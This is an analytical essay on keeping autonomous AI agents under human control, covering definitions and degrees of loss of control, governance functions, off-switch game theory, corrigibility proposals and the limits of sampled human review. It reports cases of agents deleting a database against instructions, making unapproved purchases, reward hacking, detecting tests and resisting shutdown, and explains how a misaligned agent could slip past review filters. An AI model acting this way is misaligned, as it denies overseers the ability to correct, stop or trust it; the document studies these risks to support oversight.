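# Keeping highly autonomous AI systems under human control when deployment runs ahead of governance

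## What it means to control an autonomous AI system, and what governance adds

In July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. The panel consists of forty scientists and other experts. The UN General Assembly created it in 2025, and the *Preliminary Report* is its first assessment. The report is a consensus document, so members need not agree with every line. A later passage uses the milder word "underdeveloped". The panel's mandate excludes military AI. For civilian systems, the panel sees no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and it notes that evidence of violations is accumulating while companies continue to deploy these agents.

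### Agents and autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and uses tools to pursue a goal, instead of only answering questions as a chatbot does. For example, an agent can compare fares, open the airline's website, fill in the passenger's name and pay for the flight. Agents now browse the web, run code, operate whole computers and assign work to other agents.

Autonomy means how much an agent does, and for how long, without a human deciding the steps. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed a five-level scale based on the user's role. At the first and lowest level, the user is an operator, who makes the decisions and calls on the agent for help. At the second, the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent. At the third, the user is a consultant, who lets the agent lead and gives advice when it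 asks. At the fourth, the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it needs a sign-off or gets stuck. At the fifth, the user is an observer, whose only real means of control is an emergency off switch.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from the model's capability. If they are right, part of the control problem is a choice made by a company, which may be the developer that builds the model or the deployer that puts it to use. A very capable model can work for a user who remains an operator, provided somebody is willing to accept slower work.

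The scale takes little account of duration, though. A person who approves ten minutes of work has the same level of control on it as one who approves a week of work. Duration has been increasing fastest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study that measured certain software tasks by the time a human expert would need to complete them. The length of the tasks that leading systems could finish doubled every four to seven months. By the end of 2026, the best agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

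### Directing, limiting and stopping

Human control is people's ability to direct a system, limit what it does and stop it. Any one of these can fail while the others still work. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives two examples. Users fail to direct an AI system when it cheats on a test, getting a high score in a way its designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Limits failed when a coding agent wiped an entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing. On stopping a system, the UN panel cites laboratory tests in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

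The database case also shows that verbal instructions are weak limits, because they work only if the agent follows them. Firmer limits restrict an agent's affordances and permissions. An affordance is a resource or channel through which a system can affect the world, such as a payment account; a permission is an authorisation to use that affordance in a given way. Stix and colleagues describe a user who asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought it, although OpenAI had trained the agent to ask before any irreversible step. The rule of least privilege gives a system only the permissions its task needs, so under that rule an agent that looks up prices would have been unable to pay. A circuit breaker is a cruder device that people set up in advance to halt activity automatically when it passes a limit. For example, a spending cap can freeze the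 account.

Human oversight is the watching, reviewing and intervening through which people exercise control. The UN panel warns that adding a human reviewer at the end of a workflow, or even at every step, does not automatically improve outcomes. Much also depends on the system's corrigibility, which is its disposition to accept correction and shutdown. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend, may conceal what it does or resist being switched off. Control also has to work when a system malfunctions without being misaligned, which Stix and colleagues expect would still happen occasionally even if somebody solved the alignment problem.

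Some researchers question whether control over AI systems is the right thing to worry about. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize most writing on the subject for not defining control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a capacity to keep revising goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough power to deal with obstacles, and subsystems whose goals fit those of the whole. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a hospital that can switch off its scheduling agent at any moment still controls the agent, but it has lost some control of its own operations if it no longer employs anyone who can draw up a rota.

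That is a real gap in the narrower definition, because an off switch is only as useful as whatever people can fall back on when they use it. But under the wider definition, loss of control is no longer specific to autonomous AI, and Chin and colleagues themselves say that the potential for it has existed for a long time. Control in this wider sense is also harder to test than the ability to direct, limit and stop a system.

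### When control counts as lost

The main official definitions disagree about whether control has to be gone for good.

Independent experts drafted *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission has confirmed it as an adequate voluntary tool. The code, as Stix and colleagues quote it, defines loss of control as the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Under this definition, the loss can be temporary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by over 100 experts, uses a much stricter definition. Under that definition, control is lost only when nobody controls one or more general-purpose systems any longer and people could get it back only at very great cost, if at all.

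The previous edition of that report used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps it. The two editions' wordings are closer to each other than to the EU's, but they differ. Whether a path is clear depends on what people can see at the time, while the cost of recovery may become known only afterwards. For example, a team could see no clear path to regaining control and then find a low-cost fix the next day.

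The UN panel does not formally define loss of control, but treats it as a risk that grows as agents gain more agency. It links this risk mainly to systems that hide their capabilities or intentions from the people testing them.

Read literally, the EU code's definition of loss of control covers the deleted database, because the user could not reliably direct the agent. The case falls far short of the Safety Report's definition, because the owners regained control easily. Other papers use even broader definitions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss-of-control events from public information, acknowledges that a chatbot bypassing a guardrail technically qualifies.

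Much of this disagreement is probably about purpose. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's wording because it limits emergency planning to catastrophes. That suits an emergency plan, which ministers would not want to trigger over a lost database, but it suits everyday supervision less well, because supervisors need to act before recovery becomes extremely costly. A workable common definition of loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, with the difficulty of recovery treated as a separate question.

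Bengio and colleagues deal mainly with active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight. Loss of control can also be passive, when people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control without any system opposing them. The hospital without a rota clerk is moving toward this passive loss of control.

### Three degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for anyone to estimate the harm they would cause. They placed these 12 on two separate scales, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both preventing further unintended actions by the system and halting the damage already under way. It does not include how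 hard the damage is to repair.

Three degrees came out of this.

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. The deleted database and the unapproved purchase belong here.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and staff eventually pull the systems offline while the AI resists removal. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in this band.
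- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The other four scenarios are here, and all of them end in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only for events that cause more than about $1.4 billion of economic damage, and call anything below that "deviation". They took the threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event from $1 billion upwards, and adjusted it for inflation. They argue that the EU code should be read the same way, for two reasons. The first is legal and seems right. The code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, which by definition has a significant impact on the EU market, and the loss of one database has no such impact. The second is that none of the 12 concrete scenarios they found in the literature falls below the threshold, and even the least damaging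 comes to $30 billion, some twenty times higher. This reason is weaker, because they had picked works that reflect on the implications of future AI progress, and such works naturally focus on disasters.

Another limitation of the chart is that it uses the same cost estimate for both axes, because persistence was so hard to estimate. This puts every scenario on a single diagonal, yet the cases off the diagonal are the ones that justify having two axes. An agent with access to a trading system could do enormous damage in minutes and then stop at the first command, whereas a nuisance program that keeps reappearing does little harm but is very hard to remove. The trading agent calls for limits set in advance, and the nuisance program calls for better ways to stop it. The concepts are therefore more useful than the plot, and the paper acknowledges that none of its boundaries is exact. It also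 allows that small deviations may be early warnings of something larger, and that it may be hard to tell when control was lost.

Experts disagree sharply about how likely the upper degrees of loss of control are. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them. Bengio and colleagues say that loss of control would require three conditions at once: systems capable of undermining control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. They based that judgement partly on agents' failures at long tasks, the part of their reasoning that is now most out of date.

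### What governance would have to supply

Governance consists of the laws, institutions, standards and company rules that decide who may deploy what, and who is responsible for it. Of the conditions in the Safety Report, deployment is the one that people can settle without first understanding how a model works internally. Stix and colleagues concentrate on it for that reason, since researchers have not agreed on which capabilities would be dangerous or at what level. A careful deployer can do some of the work of controlling a system alone, by granting it few permissions and watching it closely, but it cannot vouch for its competitors and has no standing to judge its own safety. That leaves seven functions for governance.

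- Deciding who may deploy what. An agent that drafts letters and one that switches power lines need different rules, and some uses may need a refusal.
- Identifying agents and their operators. A bank that receives an order from an agent has to know that it is dealing with one, and whose it is. The UN panel warns of agents that cause loss and harm without an identifiable human in the loop.
- Independent testing. The companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests, and government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, and wants tests of the whole deployed system, including its tools and users.
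- Incident reporting. Under the EU code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer has two days to report its model's part in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.
- Liability. Somebody has to pay for the purchase that nobody approved. Where the law does not say whether that is the developer, the deployer or the user, each has a reason to leave precautions to the others.
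- Authority to stop a system. This takes a legal power and a technical means of using it. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the developer cannot recall the copies, so an order to the developer achieves little.
- Emergency response. Somebody has to have worked out beforehand who does what when an agent cannot be stopped in the ordinary way.

Governance is adequate when these functions work in practice. A reporting duty that companies ignore is not adequate, nor is a shutdown order that no engineer can carry out. It is hard to tell whether current governance meets this standard, because the UN panel found over 40 types of governance instrument but little measurement of their real-world effect. Some have no measuring tools, and others measure only inputs. The panel adds that human oversight is not yet a measurable requirement, because it lacks concrete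 expectations about when people intervene and whether they can reverse what an agent has done.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* warned policymakers that humans could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors first circulated the paper in October 2023, before most of the current agents existed, and published it in *Science* in May 2024. They observed that governance initiatives at the time barely addressed autonomous systems. They wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also argued that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally dangerous future models, restrict their autonomy in key social roles, and halt them if worrying capabilities appeared.

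In 2023 this debate was largely about products that companies hoped to build, but agents are now in commercial use. According to the UN panel, AI reportedly writes 75% of AI developers' new code. In addition to the EU code, California's Senate Bill 53 now requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models. But most risk management was still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues reviewed it in February 2026. Leading companies still set their own thresholds for holding a model back, with no standard test or outside check.

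## Theory: why control gets harder as autonomy grows

A legal power to stop an AI agent is useful only if the agent stops when someone exercises it. Long before such agents existed, theorists doubted that they would. They argued that a machine with a goal and enough freedom to protect that goal might resist being stopped, even without malice or a survival instinct. Autonomy also makes oversight harder because an agent that does more without asking leaves more for people to check.

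### Reasons to avoid shutdown

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and guard their goals against modification. He expected these drives to appear "unless explicitly counteracted". *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on self-protection, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". Even a robot that doesn't mind being shut down will fail to deliver the coffee if somebody switches it off on the way, so a plan that keeps the switch out of reach scores slightly better than the same plan without that precaution.

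The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means would help with a wide range of final goals. His list includes survival and keeping one's present goals. Keeping goals matters for control because correcting an agent often means changing them. An agent that maximises A will judge a future in which it maximises B by the standard of A, and rate it poorly, even if it knows that its programmers meant it to maximise B.

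The argument already appears in legal scholarship. *The Law of Stop* (2026) distinguishes AI from ordinary engineered systems by its capacity to model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it.

Bostrom's thesis is weakest where it infers that an agent will pursue something because it would help the agent. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates these two claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested the thesis with decision theory. He drew an agent's desires at random from all possible desires and asked what it would rationally choose when given a decision. He found no ground for giving better than even odds to choices that promote the agent's survival. He did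 find biases towards choices that preserve its desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open for later. His result therefore weakens the argument that AI would resist shutdown more than the argument that it would resist correction.

Random desires are an artificial assumption, though, and it is not obvious whether a more realistic one would make resistance to shutdown more or less likely. Developers train agents to finish tasks, and shutdown interrupts tasks. But training can also teach an agent much about what people want. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar on this ground. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training, whatever that function implies in other situations. On that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal goats or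 garden snakes is no more likely to leave an unattended albino snake alone than to steal it, but current models generalise far better than that.

A more basic objection is that a trained model may not be a goal-maximiser. The theory treats an agent as something that ranks outcomes and picks the best one. Developers train language models to predict text and then reward some outputs over others, which does not guarantee a single stable goal. Gallow raises the good question of why a system could not direct air traffic or manage somebody's finances without wanting anything, though he sets it aside for the sake of argument.

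If models don't maximise anything in general, that probably weakens the argument less than it seems to. A model can still cause trouble if it behaves, on its current task, as if finishing mattered more than stopping. This becomes more plausible as tasks get longer, because an agent has to persist through obstacles to complete a day's work, and it can treat a shutdown notice as another obstacle. Resistance to shutdown may also arise without any such calculation. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes how a system could come to treat staying on as an end in itself. In one of its examples, the human wants the agent to shut down, but the agent gets reward for each step towards doing so, which gives it an incentive to stay on and keep collecting reward.

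### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent would have reason to leave its off switch alone. Their agent is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The agent aims to maximise value for that human but does not know U, and has only a set of beliefs about it. It can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U;
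- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, after which the human either allows it, yielding U, or switches the agent off, yielding 0.

A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0). Averaged over the agent's beliefs, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], acting is worth E[U], and switching off is worth 0. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is worth at least as much as either alternative. It is worth more than both whenever the agent gives some probability to both a good and a bad result.

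For example, suppose an agent could merge two customer databases overnight. It estimates an 0.8 probability that the merger is worth +10 and an 0.2 probability that it is worth −20. The expected value of acting is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. The expected value of deferring to a human who always judges correctly is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The difference of 4 is the expected loss that the human prevents. The agent defers because it can learn about U from the human's answer, not because it follows a rule about obedience.

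That is also why the result depends on how accurate the human's answers are. If the human errs at rate e in both directions, the good merger goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. When e exceeds 1/3, this falls below 4, and an agent that cares only about the human's interests does better by not asking.

This threshold depends heavily on the agent's confidence. If the payoffs stay the same but the odds change to 0.99 and 0.01, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so deferring is no longer better once the human errs about 2% of the time. A reviewer who is wrong once in ten decisions is well worth consulting for an agent that is 80% sure, but not for one that is 99% sure. The calculation is the same whether or not the agent's confidence is justified.

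Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. Few people would disagree, but in the game the agent itself works out whether it is dealing with a toddler.

A flat error rate is a little unfair to people, who tend to take more care when more is at stake. The original model allows for this by making errors likely only where little hangs on the decision. If the agent's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

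σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is how steeply the human's chance of approving the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the agent's best guess. More uncertainty raises the incentive when approval rises with value. If the human's decisions do not respond to U, π′ is zero and the off switch carries no information about U, so the agent has nothing to gain by leaving it connected. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) later solved the game for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and found that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

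Designers cannot simply make an agent more uncertain to get it to defer to humans, because an agent that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants gets less done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows more steeply when the agent has more actions to choose from. Building in deference therefore sacrifices more performance in an agent with wide freedom of action.

### Where the assumptions give way

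The game makes the human the agent's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that whether the agent defers then depends on where it can get information as well as on how well calibrated it is. An agent that runs unsupervised for several hours with web access has many sources besides the human.

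The agent may also know things that its supervisor does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extended the model to players who see different things, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. Suppose the agent merging the databases has read a log that shows the merger is safe, while the manager has seen only an alarming error message. The manager, reasoning correctly from the message, would stop the merger. If the agent shares the manager's aims but cannot pass on the log, it serves those aims better by going ahead. The difference in what they know tends to grow with every hour the agent works unsupervised.

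Errors in the agent's own design are worse, because an off switch is meant for cases where something else has already gone wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built games in which the agent had a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function, which made it count a certain harm as a benefit. The harm was possible in half of all cases. In the 5% of cases with both the error and the possible harm, the agent ignored the order to stop because its reward function rated continuing highly, and the human lost 50. This lowered the human's average result by 2.5, more than the game's best possible result of 2, so no strategy available to the human could make the game worth playing.

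Carey then hard-coded the agent to obey the stop order. The human could now gain 0.9 on average, although the advantage disappeared if the agent had a profitable route that avoided the point where the button worked. He concluded that safety should rest on something like one small, verified module rather than on a whole set of beliefs and values being free of mistakes. This is perhaps the most practical result in the theory of shutdown. It supports using spending caps, narrow permissions and power switches that work whatever the agent believes, provided the agent cannot get around them.

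*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes an agent that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, and that nobody has a dependable way to build one.

### Building an agent that accepts correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes how a corrigible, or correctable, agent would behave. Such an agent would tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, and would not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It would repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any agents it created would have to be corrigible too.

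They did not think that uncertainty about goals would be enough to make an agent accept correction. If programmers told an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction but left it unsure what satisfies them, it would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it would have no doubts about the instruction itself, which is mistaken.

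Their test case was a shutdown button. The agent gets its ordinary utility if nobody presses the button, and a reward for shutting down if somebody does. If the reward is too low, the agent has an incentive to prevent the press. If it is too high, the agent has an incentive to get the button pressed, possibly by doing something harmful enough to alarm its programmers. A technique called utility indifference is meant to remove both incentives by adjusting the shutdown reward to equal the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button.

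An agent designed to be indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed does shut down when somebody presses it, but it can behave strangely. Suppose the agent gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It values watching the toss at 5, but it values building an arm that presses the button on tails at 10. This is because it calculates as if nobody will ever press the button, and with the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The agent also won't give up even a small amount of utility to make sure that the machinery or software it builds obeys the button. That was a remote concern in 2015, but agents now routinely assign work to other agents.

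Thornley proved in *The Shutdown Problem* that if an agent's choices satisfy a few harmless-looking assumptions, it will in many cases prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button, even when it must sacrifice something to do so. More patient agents will sacrifice more. This is a problem for long autonomous tasks, which require an agent that gives weight to distant results.

Thorstad replies that the theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything. His dog would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to stop is evidence that carrying on may do harm, and an agent with any regard for human wishes would take it into account. This is a fair criticism of the theorem as a prediction of catastrophe. But it relies on the same reasoning as the off-switch game and shares that game's weak points, because the agent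 has to give weight to the request and may be misinformed or badly designed.

Thornley's own remedy is to drop an assumption that the theorems share, that an agent's preferences are complete. He defines preference purely by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option if it always picks it and lacks a preference if it picks at random. Somebody might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No single score for each flavour can represent those choices. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences with this structure about how long they operate. Such an agent has preferences between courses of action that end in shutdown at the same time, but none between courses that end at different times. Slightly improving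 one of two courses that end at different times does not make the agent prefer it, so the agent has no reason to give anything up for a longer run. Thornley argues that this would hold even for an agent that otherwise wanted only to make paperclips, which is why he calls it a third line of defence, behind full alignment and a trained aversion to resisting shutdown.

A classic worry is that traders can exploit agents with incomplete preferences by leading them through a series of swaps until they pay for something they could have had for free. A capable agent might then complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it.

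In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested the training method on agents that collect coins in small grid mazes, each containing a button that delays shutdown. The reward shrank whenever an agent chose one run length more often than its share. The agent could not see its earlier choices, so choosing a length at random was its best strategy. In new mazes, the agents scored about 0.75 for both neutrality between run lengths and usefulness. A language model choosing among written options scored 0.96 for neutrality and the maximum for usefulness.

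Thorstad objects to the usefulness measure, which compares an agent only with the best it could have done in the running time it happened to choose. If pressing the button gave it time to collect a hundred coins instead of one, a fully neutral agent would still choose at random, with equal odds, whether to press. He calls this loss a safety tax, and it can be arbitrarily large. Part of the loss seems acceptable, because the method is meant to prevent agents from extending their own running time whenever they could get more done, but buyers would notice that the agent collected fewer coins than it could have.

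Other recent proposals work on the agent's values directly. *The Law of Stop* cites an argument by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, that an agent should lose infinitely more utility by evading shutdown than it could gain from its task, so that no amount of success could make evasion worthwhile. Soares and colleagues had already objected that penalties in general give an agent an incentive to look for conduct that the definition of the offence leaves out. An infinite penalty has the same problem because it relies on the same definition. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) identifies a small set of utilities that guarantees corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game where human and agent see different things, and *Corrigibility Transformation* offers a way to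 turn any goal into one that accepts updates. Cullen and colleagues remark that many proposals for shutdownable agents are hard to implement with machine learning or hard to test on today's agents. Nobody can simply write a utility function into a trained language model, so a proof about the function does not yet apply to the model.

### The arithmetic of review

An agent that obeys every request to stop still needs somebody to make the request in time.

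Suppose a company runs a thousand agents and each takes 200 actions an hour, or 200,000 in total. If a reviewer needs a minute to check each action, checking them all would take about 3,300 reviewers, more than three for every agent. If each action also had to wait a minute for approval, an agent could take at most 60 an hour, 70% fewer than before.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that this problem is structural. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the leader of a research group. If she approves every reply, she is back to making decisions one at a time. If she only reviews overall patterns occasionally, she may not learn about a breach of confidence until after the letter has been sent.

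Checking a random sample of actions takes fewer reviewers than checking them all, but random sampling is good at finding common faults, and loss of control is more likely to begin with a rare one. Checking 1% of actions takes 33 reviewers. If one agent takes a chain of five harmful actions, the chance that all five escape the sample is 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95%, so reviewers would notice the chain about 5% of the time. The same sample would catch a fault that recurred a hundred times with a probability of 63%. To catch the chain of five with 95% probability, the company would have to check 45% of all actions, which takes 1,500 reviewers.

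Even 5% is too high an estimate, because it assumes that a reviewer recognises any harmful action on sight. Often each step looks innocent. Looking up an address, drafting a letter and posting it are all ordinary office work, but the combination may be harmful. If a reviewer has to see at least two of the five steps to become suspicious, a random 1% sample of actions exposes the harm about once in a thousand times. Reviewing 1% of work sessions in full takes the same effort and gives a 1% chance of seeing the whole chain, if it falls within one session. This is ten times better for detecting harm that only shows in combination, but five times worse when any single step reveals the harm.

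The most important assumption is that every action is equally likely to be reviewed. Suppose instead that an automatic filter selects the 1%, and picks harmful actions twenty times as often as chance would. Each harmful step then has a 20% chance of review, and the same 33 reviewers catch the chain of five 67% of the time. But this figure assumes that the filter's five chances are independent. If it misses one step for a reason that applies to all five, the probability falls back to 20%. A misaligned agent, unlike a mistaken one, might also favour actions that the filter rates as safe, which could push detection below the 5% that random checks achieve. It therefore seems wise to keep some random checks alongside the filter.

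Noticing a harmful action is also less useful if nobody can undo it, as when an hourly sample turns up a payment that cannot be recovered. If only one action in 200 is irreversible, the thousand agents produce a thousand such actions an hour, and 17 reviewers can approve each one beforehand. Sorting actions by whether they can be undone may therefore achieve more than sampling at any practical rate, provided someone sorts them correctly. *The Oversight Game* formally treats the related question of when to apply limited human oversight.

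Baum and colleagues propose doing much of the work of oversight before the agent starts. The person responsible sets out rules, constraints, values and when the agent must hand a decision back. Afterwards she inspects the logs and revises the instructions for next time. This is sensible and scales much better than watching the agent work, but it relies on her being able to say in advance what she wants. Much of the theory of corrigibility exists because Soares and colleagues thought programmers were unlikely to manage that at the first attempt.

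### What theory leaves to measurement

Theory can establish what a safety claim depends on, regardless of which model is in use. If a developer says its agent will accept shutdown because the agent is unsure of its goals, Carey's games show that the claim also depends on the agent's beliefs and reward function being sound. If a deployer says people review its agents' work, anyone can ask what share they review and how they choose it, then work out how often a short chain of errors would get through.

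Theory alone can't provide the numbers. A threshold of one third is exact for the invented database merger, but only experiments on people can show how often real reviewers err and whether they err less when the stakes are high. Laboratory tests are needed to show whether trained models leave their off switches alone. Gallow, who doubts the argument for catastrophe, writes that the dangers of AI are "not easily identified from the armchair", and the same is true of its safety. A company could measure some of the missing numbers itself by planting known chains of harmful actions in its logs, counting how many its filter and reviewers catch, and checking whether the misses are isolated or clustered.

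## Theory: why deployment ahead of governance makes control harder

Suppose a company tests its reviewers by planting harmful actions in its agents' logs, and the reviewers miss most of them. During a pilot, the company can withdraw some of the agents' permissions and hire more reviewers. Two years later, its customers may have let go the staff who used to do the work and rebuilt their systems around the agents, which would make the same correction much harder. Governments face this problem on a larger scale when companies release agents before rules are in place.

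### Learning too late

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol. Car makers had designed engines around the additive and refiners had planned their output around it, so nobody could remove it without disrupting both industries.

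Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He advised decision-makers to favour options they could easily correct after discovering a mistake. He called such decisions corrigible, the word that alignment researchers later applied to agents. A firm that keeps its manual process running beside a new agent has made a corrigible decision in his sense, even if the agent resists correction.

Collingridge's dilemma now takes the form of what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence before they make consequential decisions about AI, but the evidence lags so far behind development that it may arrive too late to be useful. When the United Nations (2026) released the panel's report, Secretary-General António Guterres added that the consequences of waiting were getting worse.

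Collingridge assumed that time would reveal a technology's harms, which is less certain for AI. According to the UN panel, models can memorise published test answers, score so high that a test no longer separates a good model from a better one, and sometimes detect that they are being tested. Evidence may also arrive only after the developer has replaced the model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, which tests what AI agents can do, concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

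Some evidence stays private. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR's evaluators unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but legislators have to take them on trust. Anthropic said the redacted details could speed up other AI developers, which is a fair commercial reason and perhaps a fair safety reason too. Publishing the details might not have settled much, since METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

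The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Among other remedies, it suggests tracking agents after release through usage data and incident reports. That would shorten the delay, but the evidence would still come only from agents that people already use. Developers of open-weight models also can't collect usage data from copies that run elsewhere.

### How many doublings fit into one law

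The UN panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of tasks AI agents can complete. At that rate, task length would double about 3.4 to 6 times during a two-year law-making process. An agent that could finish a one-hour task when officials began drafting could finish a task of 11 to 64 hours when the law took effect. The EU's AI Act took longer, more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

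The measurements allow an even wider range. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. This length doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days from 2023 onwards, and every 89 days from 2024 onwards. At the fastest rate, it would grow about 300-fold in two years.

These figures depend on which tasks the testers choose. When METR revised its task set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had also timed humans on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. That factor is 1.2 doublings, so the error would move the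 date at which agents reach a given task length by five to eight months, which is tolerable for a legislature.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It compares projections of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. For September 2026, the projected task length at an 80% success rate was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of roughly 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of roughly 9 minutes. The gap had been widening since June. Naam attributes it partly to benchmarks, which favour tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed over messier ordinary work.

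If he is right, lawmakers have more time than the doublings suggest, at least for rules about the work that agents do well. This is less reassuring for control. An 80% success rate is a standard for a useful product, but an agent that succeeds at an unauthorised action in one of every ten attempts is already a hazard when a thousand copies are running.

How much the doublings matter also depends on the rule. A rule that exempts agents below some capability threshold goes out of date when tasks get longer, possibly before it comes into force, but a duty to keep logs and to be able to switch an agent off does not.

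A legislature could start early if it knew when a capability would arrive. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

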